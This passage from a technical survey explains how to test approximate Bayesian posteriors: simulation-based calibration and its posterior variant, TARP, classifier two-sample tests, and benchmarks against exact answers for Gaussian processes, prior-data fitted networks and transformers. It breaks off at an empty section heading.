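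It took about 20 simulations to detect a posterior that ignored only the first of the three pairs. With 20 pairs, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, because leaving out one pair barely changes the posterior. Checking the likelihood of the ignored pair alone revealed the error much sooner. In another test, the posterior had the right distribution for each of two means but treated them as independent. The checks on each mean passed, but those on their sum, difference and product failed. The check on the joint likelihood failed after the fewest simulations.

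The joint likelihood is not always the best quantity to test. In one case from a discussion among users of Stan, a language for Bayesian models, the parameters were four proportions in increasing order, and one way of coding them had an exponent that was off by one. The estimates were only slightly biased, and Modrák and colleagues doubt that an informal check would have caught the mistake. Checking the smallest proportion or the log prior density revealed it fastest, while checking the likelihood was slow.

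They recommend ranking the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the analysis. Every further quantity adds a chance of a false alarm. For any short list of quantities, they could still construct wrong posteriors that pass, but this took careful work, and they found it hard to think of a plausible bug that would have the same effect.

### Starting from the observed data

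SBC averages over every dataset the prior considers plausible. *GenSBI* (2026), a software toolkit for inference with simulators, warns that a pass therefore doesn't guarantee a correct posterior for any particular observation. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, focus the test on the observed dataset by using its posterior as the new prior:

1. Run the method on the observed data and draw θ* from the result.
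2. Simulate a new dataset from the model with θ*.
3. Run the method on the observed and simulated data together.
4. Rank θ* among the new draws, and repeat.

In the slope example, θ* comes from N(0.5, 0.5), the posterior after observing y = 1. The exact posterior given both y and the simulated outcome y′ is N((1 + y′)/3, 1/3), and the ranks of θ* among draws from it are uniform over repeated simulations.

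The refit has to include the observed data as well as the simulated data y′. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) works through an example that refits with only the original prior and y′. This pulls the estimates towards 0, while the true values are centred on 0.5. Even the exact posterior then fails the test, because θ* is on average 0.35 posterior standard deviations above the mean of the refitted draws. Adjusting for this apparent error would replace the correct posterior, N(0.5, 0.5), with N(0.75, 0.375).

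Säilynoja and colleagues compared posterior SBC with ordinary SBC in three case studies. The first model had 50 groups of five observations, with a population mean and a spread between groups. It can be coded in two mathematically equivalent ways, and MCMC has trouble with each on some datasets because the posterior narrows like a funnel. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulated datasets found no noticeable problem with either version. Posterior SBC found that one version failed on a dataset with a large spread between groups and little noise, and the other failed on a dataset with the opposite pattern. Stan's warnings had pointed to the same failures, but they don't show which parameters are biased or in which direction.

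The second case study, which modeled the numbers of hare and lynx pelts collected between 1900 and 1920, had the opposite result. Many datasets simulated from the model's broad priors looked nothing like real population cycles and were hard to fit. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 datasets and suggested a calibration problem in the joint likelihood. Posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500 datasets and found no such problem, so the problem probably lay in parts of the prior that the real data rule out.

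In the third, amortised networks estimated the parameters of two models of human decision-making. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. Given two real datasets, one network had a minor problem on one dataset, and the other was badly miscalibrated on both for a parameter that describes how long people take to process what they see.

Posterior SBC can also miss errors, because the method under test supplies the "true" values. A biased method can stay consistent as data are added, though Säilynoja and colleagues consider this very unlikely. The method that leaves out the prior is an example. It returns N(1, 1) after the first observation and N((1 + y′)/2, 0.5) after the second, which is correct updating from a flat prior, so it passes whichever quantity the tester ranks. A sampler that always gets stuck on the same peak would pass too, since its draws match the exact posterior under a prior confined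 to that peak. Ordinary SBC can catch both errors, so it is worth running as well when time allows.

### Correcting intervals with the same simulations

Cai and colleagues use the simulations both to test an approximation and to correct it. For each simulated dataset, they compute how far the known parameter θ* lies from the mean of the approximate posterior, in units of that posterior's standard deviation. Under exact inference, these z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 2, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 2, and the analyst widens the real dataset's posterior around its mean by that factor.

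One test used the slope example's model with every posterior made three times too narrow. The z-scores gave a correction factor of 3.08. Searching for the factor that gave each interval its stated coverage produced values between 2.98 and 3.17.

A harder test used a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools, fitted with a variational method to 1,000 simulated datasets. The correction based on the z-scores made the intervals 2.48 times as wide. The corrected 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals for the average effect all had coverage within about one percentage point of the stated level. But posteriors from long MCMC runs were only about twice as wide as the variational ones. The rest of the widening compensated for variational means that were too high for some datasets and too low for others.

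The corrected intervals have the right coverage on average but are wider than the exact posterior's. The correction also treats one parameter at a time and, like ranking only parameters, misses some errors. For example, it changes nothing for a method that always returns the prior, because that method's z-scores already have a standard deviation of 1.

### Function values and the cost of refitting

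In regression, the predictions often matter more than the parameters. An approximate posterior that misses most of the equivalent settings of a neural network's weights can fail the test on individual weights and still give correct predictions.

A tester can rank the value of the function at a few chosen inputs instead. For a Gaussian process, the tester draws the kernel settings from their prior, then draws one function at the training and test inputs together and adds noise to the training values. The tester gives the method only the noisy training data and ranks the true f(x′) among the method's draws of f(x′). The tester can also rank the difference between the function's values at two inputs, which tests whether the method captures how they vary together. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, likewise allow any quantity derived from the parameters,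 including predictions.

Prior-data fitted networks don't provide draws of the function, but the tester can still compute the PIT value of a simulated outcome, which should be uniform for the same reason as the ranks. This test is weaker because outcomes are noisy. In the slope example, halving the posterior's standard deviation reduces the coverage of 90% intervals to 59% for the slope but only to 85% for a new outcome at x = 1.

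Most of the computing time is spent refitting the model to each simulated dataset. A model that takes a minute to fit needs more than eight hours for 500 datasets on one processor, though the fits can run in parallel. Taking fewer draws per fit saves little time, because much of an MCMC run is warm-up. Modrák and colleagues also point out that checking whether each fit has converged requires the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws.

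Amortised networks need no refitting, so the whole test takes seconds. *OneFlowSBI* (2026), for example, ran it on 1,000 new datasets with 399 draws for each. The network was well calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on one, where it also had to learn to generate 92 irrelevant noise variables.

### The model itself goes untested

SBC simulates data from the assumed model, so it checks only the computation. The model in an earlier example assumed a noise variance of 1 when the true variance was 4, and its 90% prediction intervals contained about 59% of real outcomes. Exact inference in that model passes SBC on every quantity, because the simulated data also have a noise variance of 1. Talts and colleagues recommend checking the model separately by comparing its predictions with real data.

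Correcting a posterior for this kind of error requires real cases with known parameters. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network trained on plentiful simulations from an imperfect simulator. A second network, trained on a small set of real or highly accurate observations with known parameters, then learns to move the first network's draws towards the right posterior. On synthetic and real tasks, this gave more accurate posteriors than standard methods trained on simulations. The method suits sciences where controlled experiments can fix a physical parameter and record the result. In most regression problems nobody observes the true slope, so there is no data to train the second network.

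## Testing the whole posterior, and the posterior for one dataset

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) usually ranks one parameter at a time and pools the ranks over many datasets, so it can miss large errors in how parameters vary together and large errors that cancel between datasets. For example, the exact posterior for a line's slope and intercept may have a correlation of −0.9. A method that gets each parameter's distribution right but treats the two as independent will still pass.

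Pooling hides errors that differ between datasets. In the slope example, a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior, N(0, 1), has a 90% interval of ±1.645, which contains the true slope in 90% of all simulations. That share is 98% when the observation y is close to 0, 82% when it is close to 2, and 58% when it is close to 3, so the pooled figure would mislead a user who has observed y = 3.

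### Coverage of joint regions

Checking regions that span all the parameters at once can reveal an error in their joint shape. The usual choice is the highest-density region, the smallest region that holds a stated probability. Its expected coverage is the fraction of simulated datasets for which it contains the parameters that generated the data. A tester can compute this without constructing any region:

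1. Draw θ* from the prior and simulate a dataset D.
2. Draw many parameter values from the method's posterior for D, and evaluate the method's density at each of them and at θ*.
3. Record the fraction of draws with a higher density than θ*. If it is below 0.9, θ* is inside the 90% region.
4. Repeat with fresh parameters, and plot the coverage at every stated level.

An exact posterior gives a diagonal line, and an overconfident one typically gives a curve below it. In the example with a correlation of −0.9, the independent approximation's 50% region contains the true pair 59% of the time, and its 90% region contains it 88% of the time. The 9-point error at the 50% level reaches two standard errors after about 130 datasets. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, point out that this test can't show which parameter is at fault, whereas SBC can.

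Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference*, measured expected coverage for algorithms that learn posteriors from simulators. They used seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, a queue and a collision between black holes, and gave the algorithms between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worse with fewer simulations, but adding more did not always fix it.

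Amortised networks tended to be less overconfident than sequential methods, which choose each new round of simulations to suit one observed dataset. A coverage analysis took about 2,800 CPU days for a sequential method and 200 for an amortised one, because the whole sequential inference had to run again for each of 300 test datasets. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though sometimes not enough to correct the overconfidence. All the problems had at most three parameters, partly because the experiments located the credible regions by evaluating densities on a grid.

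Hermans and colleagues argue that a scientific posterior should err on the wide side, since wrongly excluding a plausible value can send research in the wrong direction, while failing to exclude an implausible one does less harm. This makes sense for a physicist who wants to rule out theories. But a method that returns the prior also meets this standard, so they recommend also measuring how much information the posterior adds to the prior.

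### Distances from a reference point

The highest-density test needs the method's density, which many generative models don't provide. It also always places its regions where the method's own density is highest, which leaves some errors invisible. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, proposed Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), which need only draws:

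1. Draw θ* from the prior and simulate a dataset D.
2. Draw many parameter values from the method's posterior for D.
3. Choose a reference point r in the parameter space.
4. Compute f, the fraction of draws that are closer to r than θ* is.
5. Repeat, and plot the fraction of datasets whose f is below each level between 0 and 1.

If the posterior is exact, θ* is distributed like any other draw, so f is uniform and the plot is a diagonal line. If the posterior is too narrow, θ* often lies outside the draws, so nearly all or nearly none of them are closer to r, and f concentrates near 0 and 1. If it is too wide, θ* tends to lie near the middle of the draws, and f concentrates around 0.5.

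Step 4 amounts to checking whether a ball around r contains θ* as often as the method claims. Lemos and colleagues prove that the approximation equals the exact posterior if this coverage is right at every level and for every rule r(D) that chooses the reference point from the data. The proof requires continuous densities and an approximation that is positive wherever the exact posterior is.

The argument depends on moving the balls. If the rule for placing them changes only for a small group of similar datasets, the average coverage must stay the same, so the coverage within that group can't depend on where the ball is. Since both densities integrate to one, they must then give every ball the same probability, and shrinking the balls shows that the densities are equal at every point.

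The slope example shows why the rule for choosing the reference point has to depend on the data. For the method that always returns the prior, f is uniform for any reference point chosen without looking at y, but it averages 0.30 instead of 0.50 when r = y. The method that leaves out the prior and returns N(y, 1) passes with r = y, but f again averages 0.30 with r = 0. A single rule can therefore miss a serious error, and nobody can try all the rules the theorem requires.

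Lemos and colleagues tested Gaussian posteriors with up to 1,000 parameters, and correct ones stayed on the diagonal. They also built a bias that varies with the true parameter so that highest-density regions keep perfect coverage. TARP detected it with every distribution of reference points they tried. Their hardest test had 256 parameters, the pixels of a distant galaxy whose image is distorted by a nearer galaxy's gravity. With 500 simulations and 1,000 draws for each, TARP distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased one.

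### Training a classifier to tell two posteriors apart

The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) uses a classifier to look for differences between two distributions. Given equal numbers of draws from the exact posterior p and the approximation q for one dataset, the test trains a classifier to predict which distribution each draw came from, then measures its accuracy on new draws. If p and q are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% on average.

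The best possible classifier assigns each θ to whichever distribution has the higher density there. Its accuracy is

½ ∫ max(p, q) dθ = ½ + ½ TV(p, q), where TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p − q| dθ

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. For two unit Gaussians one standard deviation apart, the best classifier puts its boundary halfway between the means and is right 69% of the time, so the distance is 0.38. For the independent approximation to the slope and intercept, the best classifier's accuracy is about 76%.

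The classifier's accuracy measures the size of an error but not whether the approximation is too narrow or too wide. In the slope example, the exact posterior is N(0.5, 0.5), and the best classifier has 58% accuracy in distinguishing it from either N(0.5, 0.25) or N(0.5, 1). The 90% interval of the narrower approximation contains 76% of the exact posterior's probability, and that of the wider one contains 98%. Hermans and colleagues make the same objection and recommend measuring coverage as well.

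The larger obstacle is that the test needs draws from the exact posterior, which are available only in special benchmark problems. Pairs of parameters and data remove this need. The tester draws θ* from the prior, simulates D, and labels the pair (θ*, D) with 1. The tester then draws θ from the method's posterior for the same D and labels the pair (θ, D) with 0. Each dataset is equally common in both classes, so its probability p(D) cancels, and the best classifier gives label 1 the probability

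d(θ, D) = p(θ | D) / [p(θ | D) + q(θ | D)]

The best classifier would give this same probability if it had exact posterior draws for that one dataset. The best accuracy over all pairs is one half plus half the total variation distance averaged across datasets.

The classifier's odds, d / (1 − d), equal the exact posterior density divided by the approximate one, and a good classifier estimates this ratio from the simulations. Modrák and colleagues proved that the ranks of this ratio reveal any wrong posterior.

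### Judging the posterior for one observation

Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, use this classifier to test the posterior for a single observed dataset D₀, with no exact posterior draws:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled pairs from many simulated datasets.
2. Draw parameter values from the method's posterior for D₀.
3. Average (d(θ, D₀) − ½)² over these draws.

With the best possible classifier, the average is zero only if the approximation is exact at D₀. With a classifier trained on finite data, the average is positive even if the approximation is exact. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. Accuracy would not work in step 3 because all the draws come from the approximation, and a classifier can label half of them correctly even when the approximation is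 wrong.

The values of d also show where the approximation is wrong. It puts too much probability where d is below one half and too little where d is above one half.

If the method is a normalizing flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into posterior draws by an invertible transformation, the tester can run it backwards on the true parameters and check whether the result is Gaussian. The tester can then train the comparison classifiers on pure noise, without the shuffling step, and reuse them for other flows.

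An older alternative, the local coverage test, trains several classifiers to predict from the dataset whether θ* falls inside the method's region at each of several levels. Braun and colleagues use the same idea for prediction intervals. In experiments by Linhart and colleagues, the local coverage test took about 280 seconds to compute a single test statistic, compared with 2 to 7 seconds for either version of L-C2ST.

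Their experiments included two benchmark problems whose exact posteriors can be sampled. On the one with two parameters, the flow version detected an inaccurate posterior every time, given 2,000 simulated pairs. On the one with five parameters and eight data values, both versions of L-C2ST gave much smaller errors than a C2ST with exact posterior draws as the flow's training data increased. The C2ST with exact draws rejected these posteriors at least 90% of the time, so L-C2ST would have passed some that were still wrong. This may be because L-C2ST has to learn over parameters and data together, while the other test uses only parameters.

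A model of electrical activity in the brain shows why the local test is still worth running. The model has four parameters and produces a time series of 1,024 values. Linhart and colleagues trained a flow on 50,000 simulations. Single-parameter ranks revealed no problem, but the coverage of highest-density regions did. They applied L-C2ST to nine datasets that differed only in the true value of one parameter, the gain. The measured error was smallest near a gain of 0 and grew towards the edges of the prior. At a gain of 10, the flow overestimated two parameters, underestimated the gain, and produced a posterior that was too spread out for every pair of parameters.

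### When the classifier is weak

Classifier accuracy near 50% can mean either that the posterior is right or that the classifier is poor. Deistler and colleagues warn that any diagnostic that requires training another network can introduce its own errors.

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) reduces the problem by using only the order of the classifier's scores. It ranks the score of each parameter drawn from the method's posterior among the scores of pairs that contain true parameters. If the posterior is exact, every rank is equally likely however bad the classifier is, so a poor classifier does not cause extra false alarms, but it can still cause the test to miss errors.

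In the toy example, the approximation shifts a standard Gaussian parameter by 0.5. The best classifier boundary, at 0.25, gives 60% accuracy, and about 100 test draws are enough to distinguish this from chance by two standard errors. If a badly trained classifier puts the boundary at 2.25 instead, accuracy falls to 51% and the test needs about 5,200 draws. The ranks are the same in both cases, because moving the boundary adds the same constant to every score. Turning the boundary by 90 degrees makes the scores uninformative about the shift, so neither test can detect it.

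Bansal and colleagues returned to the galaxy problem with 256 parameters, using a somewhat different model of the distortion. They mixed an exact sampler with a biased one in varying proportions and ran each test 50 times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each test rejected the posterior. In the conformal versions, the scores of the true pairs come either from one set shared by all the ranks or from a fresh set for each rank.

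| Share of bias | SBC | TARP | Ordinary C2ST | Conformal, shared set | Conformal, fresh sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact sampler) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| 1 (fully biased) | 6 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SBC never rejected the biased samplers more often than chance, and TARP rejected the worst one in only a quarter of the runs. Lemos and colleagues had found a clear difference with TARP on their version of the problem, so success on one task does not guarantee that TARP has much power on a related one. The ordinary C2ST did well here because its classifier was well trained. When Bansal and colleagues moved the classifier's weights 80% of the way towards random values, its rejection rate for the fully biased sampler fell from 100% to 40%, while the conformal versions still rejected it in 74% and 86% of runs. When they moved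 the weights 95% of the way, none of the three tests rejected it in more than 16% of runs.

The version with fresh sets is exact for any sample size but needs many more simulations, which is a problem if the simulator is slow. The other version takes the same amount of computation as an ordinary C2ST, but its false-alarm rate is correct only for large samples. Both are global tests, so they don't show which datasets have bad posteriors.

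### Good coverage with little information

A posterior can pass coverage tests even if it ignores some of the data. Suppose the slope example has two observations, y₁ and y₂, both at x = 1. The exact posterior is N((y₁ + y₂)/3, 1/3). A method that ignores y₂ returns N(y₁/2, 1/2), which is the correct posterior given y₁ alone. It therefore passes SBC on the slope, its highest-density regions have the right coverage, and it passes TARP unless the reference point depends on y₂.

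Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, found a case in cosmology where a learned posterior seems not to have used all the information in the data. They trained networks on 800 simulated universes to estimate one number, how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a Gaussian pattern. The data were statistics of how matter clusters: the power spectrum, which compares pairs of points, the bispectrum, which compares triples, and a set of wavelet coefficients. They chose the networks' settings using SBC and TARP, then tested the networks on 1,000 simulations, all with a true value of 0. For comparison, they computed posteriors from a Gaussian likelihood.

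Adding data should usually narrow a posterior. With the Gaussian likelihood, the posterior from the power spectrum and bispectrum together was at least as narrow as the narrower of the two separate posteriors in 84.3% of the simulations. With the networks, this happened in only 6.7%, or in 19.8% when Alokda and colleagues chose the settings by the training loss instead of the coverage tests.

The networks' 68% intervals contained the true value in only 58% to 62% of the simulations, depending on the statistics used, while those from the Gaussian likelihood contained it in 70% to 73%. Even exact credible intervals can have coverage above or below their stated level when the true value is fixed. Dax and colleagues distinguish a confidence set, which must contain a fixed true value often enough over repeated experiments, from a Bayesian credible set, which makes a probability statement about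 the parameter given one dataset. In the slope example with one observation, the exact 90% credible interval contains a true slope of 0 in 98% of experiments and a true slope of 2 in only 63%.

For this reason, Alokda and colleagues use the coverage figures to compare methods, not as an absolute test. But their prior was flat, and the power spectrum passed every check for Gaussian data, so its exact posterior should have coverage close to 68% at the middle of the prior. The network's 58% is more than six standard errors lower. For the bispectrum and wavelet coefficients, the Gaussian likelihood is only an approximation, which may explain part of the difference.

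The log score of the true parameters, averaged over simulated datasets, can detect when a method fails to use information in the data, even if coverage misses it. In the example with two observations, the method that ignores y₂ scores 0.203 nats worse on average than the exact posterior. The average improvement over the prior's log score also estimates the information gain that Hermans and colleagues recommend reporting. A tester can also check whether a network given more data scores worse than one given less.

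## Benchmarks where the exact answer is known

For some regression problems, the exact posterior can be found with a formula, by summing over every possible explanation of the data, or with a very long sampling run. A tester can then measure how far a method's posterior is from the exact one on each dataset, without using a classifier or averaging over thousands of simulations. But these problems are small or artificial, and the exact posterior is correct only for the prior that the benchmark's designer chose.

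### Gaussian models with a formula

If the noise and the prior are Gaussian and the output is linear in the parameters, the exact prediction is Gaussian too. This covers the slope example, polynomial regression with a known noise level, and Gaussian processes with fixed kernel settings. In the KL formula for two Gaussians, the term with the difference in means measures the loss from a wrong mean, and the remaining terms measure the loss from a wrong variance, whereas an average log score would give only the total. In the slope example, the exact prediction at x = 1 is N(0.5, 1.5). A method that returns N(0.8, 1.5) loses 0.030 nats, all because of its mean. A method that ignores the uncertainty about the slope and returns N(0.5, 1) loses 0.047 nats, all because of its variance.

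Young used this formula to analyse why a latent neural process does not match the exact answer even when its training functions come from a known Gaussian process. The result is an upper bound on the average KL divergence, with terms for label contamination, an information bottleneck and amortisation error.

Label contamination is an error in the predicted variance caused by the observed outcomes. The variance of a Gaussian process prediction depends on where the observations are but not on their values, so in the slope example it is 1.5 whether the observation was y = 1 or y = 5. A neural process computes its variance from an average that mixes inputs with outcomes. Young tested a trained network by keeping the inputs fixed, redrawing the outcomes and recording how much the predicted variance changed. Under exact inference it would not change. The network's predicted variance had a standard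 deviation of about 0.46, which was nearly the same with 5 observations as with 1,000. Only a small part of it, due to observation noise, shrank as data accumulated.

The information bottleneck arises because the network compresses all the observations into d numbers. One can write a kernel as an infinite sum of basis functions with declining weights, and d numbers keep at most the first d of them. How fast the bound falls as d grows depends on the kernel. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, whose functions are fairly rough, the bound with one input falls as 1/d³, so reducing it to a thousandth takes ten times as many numbers. For the very smooth squared-exponential kernel, it falls faster than exponentially.

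Amortisation error arises because one network is used for every dataset. Young gives a small example with two observations and a one-number summary. The exact posterior variance of the hidden variable is 0.30 for observations at 0.10 and 0.90, and 0.94 for the much less informative pair at 0.45 and 0.55. Both pairs have the same average summary, so the network must return the same uncertainty for both, and the resulting error averages about 0.1 nats. Averaging products of the features, rather than the features themselves, removes most of this error. In a test with 100 observations and three features, the error was 0.0052 nats with ordinary averaging and 0.0005 with products.

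This only partly accounts for a trained network's error. The bound may be loose, one part of the bottleneck term has no explicit size, and the experiments measured the pieces in separate set-ups, using an idealised encoder for the amortisation error. The resulting advice to predict the variance from the inputs alone also depends on the kernel being fixed. If the noise level is unknown, widely scattered outcomes are evidence of a noisy process, so the exact variance depends on the outcomes too. Young limits the recommendation for this reason.

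Exact answers are also available for larger Gaussian processes, but they take longer to compute. Ober and colleagues point out that Gaussian process regression is unusual because its posterior is slow to compute but not intractable, and many approximations reach it with enough computation. Two approximations that are both nearly exact on a dataset must therefore closely agree, and checking that they do is a useful test of new software. Their test scores will then be too similar to rank them, so Ober and colleagues recommend comparing the number of datasets on which each method gets close to the exact answer and the amount of computation it needs. The comparison has to use the same kernel settings for every method.

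### Adding up every explanation

The exact posterior for a Gaussian process with unknown settings generally has no formula, but a computer can calculate it if there are only finitely many possible settings. Each setting has a closed-form marginal likelihood, and multiplying it by the setting's prior probability gives its weight. The sum of the weights is the marginal likelihood of the whole model, and dividing each weight by this sum gives the setting's exact posterior probability. The exact prediction is then an average of Gaussians, one per setting, weighted by these probabilities.

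*SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) tests a prior-data fitted network against exact answers, computed by summing over every combination of active variables and kernel settings. The network predicts an outcome and estimates, for each input variable, the probability that the outcome depends on it. The test used 2,000 simulated datasets with 6 to 12 variables. Any subset of the variables could be active, and the kernel settings came from a grid of 27 points, so the largest problems had 4,096 × 27 = 110,592 terms to sum.

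| Method | Gap in log loss to the exact posterior (nats) | Average error in a variable's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, 25,000 training steps | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| Smaller network, 100,000 steps | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Larger network, 80,000 steps | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Gaussian process with a single fitted setting | 0.117 | – |
| DART (Bayesian regression trees) | 0.180 | 0.335 |

The datasets come from the prior, so the gap in log loss estimates the average KL divergence from the exact prediction to the network's. More training and a larger network both reduced the gap, which suggests that the remaining error is not a fixed limit of the approach. Luo also compared which variables had a probability above one half of being active under the network and under the exact posterior. The two sets matched completely on 78% of the datasets for the first network and 85% for the largest. The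 5% of variables whose exact probability was within 0.1 of one half accounted for 44% of the disagreements.

Part of DART's gap comes from its tree-based prior rather than from inference error, so even a perfect DART sampler would have a gap here.

The networks in the table also differ from the main model, which Luo recommends for real data. Luo trained them specially on the Gaussian process prior because the main model's prior is a mixture of neural networks, trees, interactions and other functions that nobody can enumerate. The main model also takes up to 500 variables, and each added variable doubles the number of subsets, so 30 variables already give about a billion. The evidence for the main model is its calibration. On 10,000 new datasets from its own prior, its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only 0.0005 on average. This is reassuring but weaker evidence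 than a match with exact answers, because a network that gave every variable a probability equal to the overall share of active variables would also be calibrated.

### Long sampling runs

When neither a formula nor enumeration is available, researchers usually run MCMC for a long time and treat its output as exact. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) did this for logistic regression, which has no closed-form posterior. They gave the reference sampler the true prior for each simulated dataset and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of several other methods.

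Stored reference runs save others from repeating the computation. The database posteriordb, by Måns Magnusson and colleagues, pairs models written in Stan with datasets and, for many of them, reference draws. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues did something similar for simulators in *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021). Each of their ten tasks has ten observations, with 10,000 reference draws per observation, so the classifier two-sample test can be applied directly. No algorithm they tested was best on every task.

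References of this kind can also test joint posteriors over parameters, which most prior-data fitted networks don't return. Arik Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to produce draws from the joint posterior for generalised linear models, factor analysis and Gaussian mixtures. They found the draws similar in quality to those from MCMC. When MCMC supplies the reference, such a comparison can show that a network is as good as MCMC but not that it is better.

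Random error from a finite number of draws rarely makes the reference unreliable. In the slope example, averaging the predictions of S independent posterior draws gives a predictive density about 0.25/S nats from the exact one. With 1,000 draws that is 0.00025 nats, far below the 0.016 nats of Luo's best network. MCMC needs more draws because they are correlated, but a long run can supply them.

A missed peak does much more damage. Suppose the posterior has two equal, widely separated peaks and the reference run found only one. A method that returns the exact posterior then appears wrong by log 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that missed the same peak gets a perfect score. Using several chains with scattered starting points makes this less likely but can't rule it out. For a neural network, no chain can visit all the equivalent copies of a solution, so a reference such as the Hamiltonian Monte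 Carlo run of Yao and colleagues (2019) is more credible for predictions than for individual weights.

There are two useful checks on the reference itself. One is to run the same sampler on a model whose exact prediction has a formula, such as the linear regression version of Zhu and colleagues' problem. The other is to compare log scores on data simulated from the prior. If another method reliably scores better than the reference there, as Müller and colleagues' network did against short runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference is wrong.

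### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call small artificial tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" when the exact answer can be computed and there are too many possible cases for a network to memorise. They wanted to know whether transformers carry out Bayesian inference or only imitate its results on familiar data.

One such task is linear regression with three weights, each drawn from N(0, 1), and noise with variance 0.25. A network is given six examples and predicts the outcome for a new input, as probabilities for 41 bins between −5 and 5. After 50,000 training steps, a transformer with 857,000 parameters was 0.034 nats from the exact prediction. A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, was 0.22 nats away with the same number of parameters. A forecast that ignored the six examples would be somewhat less than 1 nat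 away, so even the perceptron learned a good deal from them.

The transformer came closer to the exact answer on two other tasks than it did on regression. In the first, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, and the network must predict which symbol the next one maps to. The exact answer spreads the probability evenly over the outputs that have not appeared yet. The KL divergence was 0.0008 nats, about a fortieth of the regression figure. In the second, the network must follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and the divergence was 0.0001 nats.

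The main measure in this work is the average difference in entropy between the network's prediction and the exact one, rather than the KL divergence. Different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, N(0.5, 1.5) and N(5, 1.5) have equal entropy, but the KL divergence between them is 6.75 nats. In the mapping task, a uniform distribution over ten outputs that have already appeared has the same entropy as one over the ten that are still available.

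Entropy is an especially weak test for regression with known noise and a fixed Gaussian prior. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, and in these models the exact variance doesn't depend on the outcomes. A network could therefore match the exact entropy on every dataset while ignoring the outcomes and getting every mean wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that matching entropy is not sufficient, so they also report KL and total variation distances for the mapping and hidden Markov tasks. These figures are inconsistent, however. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. The reported distance of 0.018 on the hidden Markov task therefore implies a KL divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, about six times the reported 0.00011. The conflict would remain even if the reported distance left out the usual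 factor of one half. Both errors are small either way, but the last digits reported are somewhat doubtful.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

The tasks above fix the kind of model in advance. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made the kind of model uncertain too, so computing the exact answer requires marginal likelihoods. In one task, a coin flip decides whether a mapping of 16 symbols to themselves is a shift, which adds the same amount to every symbol and wraps around at 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. There are 16 shifts and about 2 × 10¹³ arbitrary mappings.

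The first example is equally likely under both kinds of mapping. If the mapping is a shift, that example determines it, so the second example has probability 1. Under an arbitrary mapping, the second example has probability 1/15. Two examples that agree with a shift therefore raise its probability from 50% to 93.8%, and a third, with probability 1/14 under an arbitrary mapping, raises it to 99.5%. After three such examples, an exact forecaster is almost certain of the next output, while one that only rules out used outputs still has 13 candidates.

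The table gives the average error in predictive entropy, in bits, for transformers with 2.8 million parameters. The alternative is always an arbitrary mapping. In the last column, the symbols have new meanings in every sequence.

| Rule the network has to recognise | Symbols keep their meaning | Symbols relabelled in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols swapped in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Shift by a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
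| Multiplication by a constant, modulo 17 | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Straight line, modulo 17 | 1.11 | – |

The 0.01-bit agreement in the top row is for the pairing task, where the network only has to detect that a symbol appeared earlier as an output and look up its partner. The network's implied probability that the rule was a pairing was also within 0.004 of the exact value on average. On a task with two competing structured rules, pairs and cycles of three, that probability was more accurate, but the entropy error rose to about 0.08 bits.

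Relabelling makes no difference to exact inference in the shift task, because each relabelled sequence begins with a header that gives the order of the symbols. The network's error was nevertheless 1.28 bits, almost exactly that of a forecaster that rules out used outputs but never considers a shift. A larger network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. When Dalal and colleagues used one arbitrary relabelling for all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits. The network can therefore do the arithmetic but has difficulty connecting it to a new set of labels.

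The failure on straight lines matters more for regression. It occurred with ordinary number symbols and persisted in a network with 25 million parameters, across eight training runs. A network of the same size had an error of 0.008 bits on shifts. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning on shifts, so better training might still fix the failure. Modular arithmetic is also an unusual kind of regression, because nearby inputs need not have nearby outputs. Still, the results are a good reason to test on the kind of function one cares about, since networks of the same size were nearly exact on one rule and learned nothing about another.

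### When the prior changes

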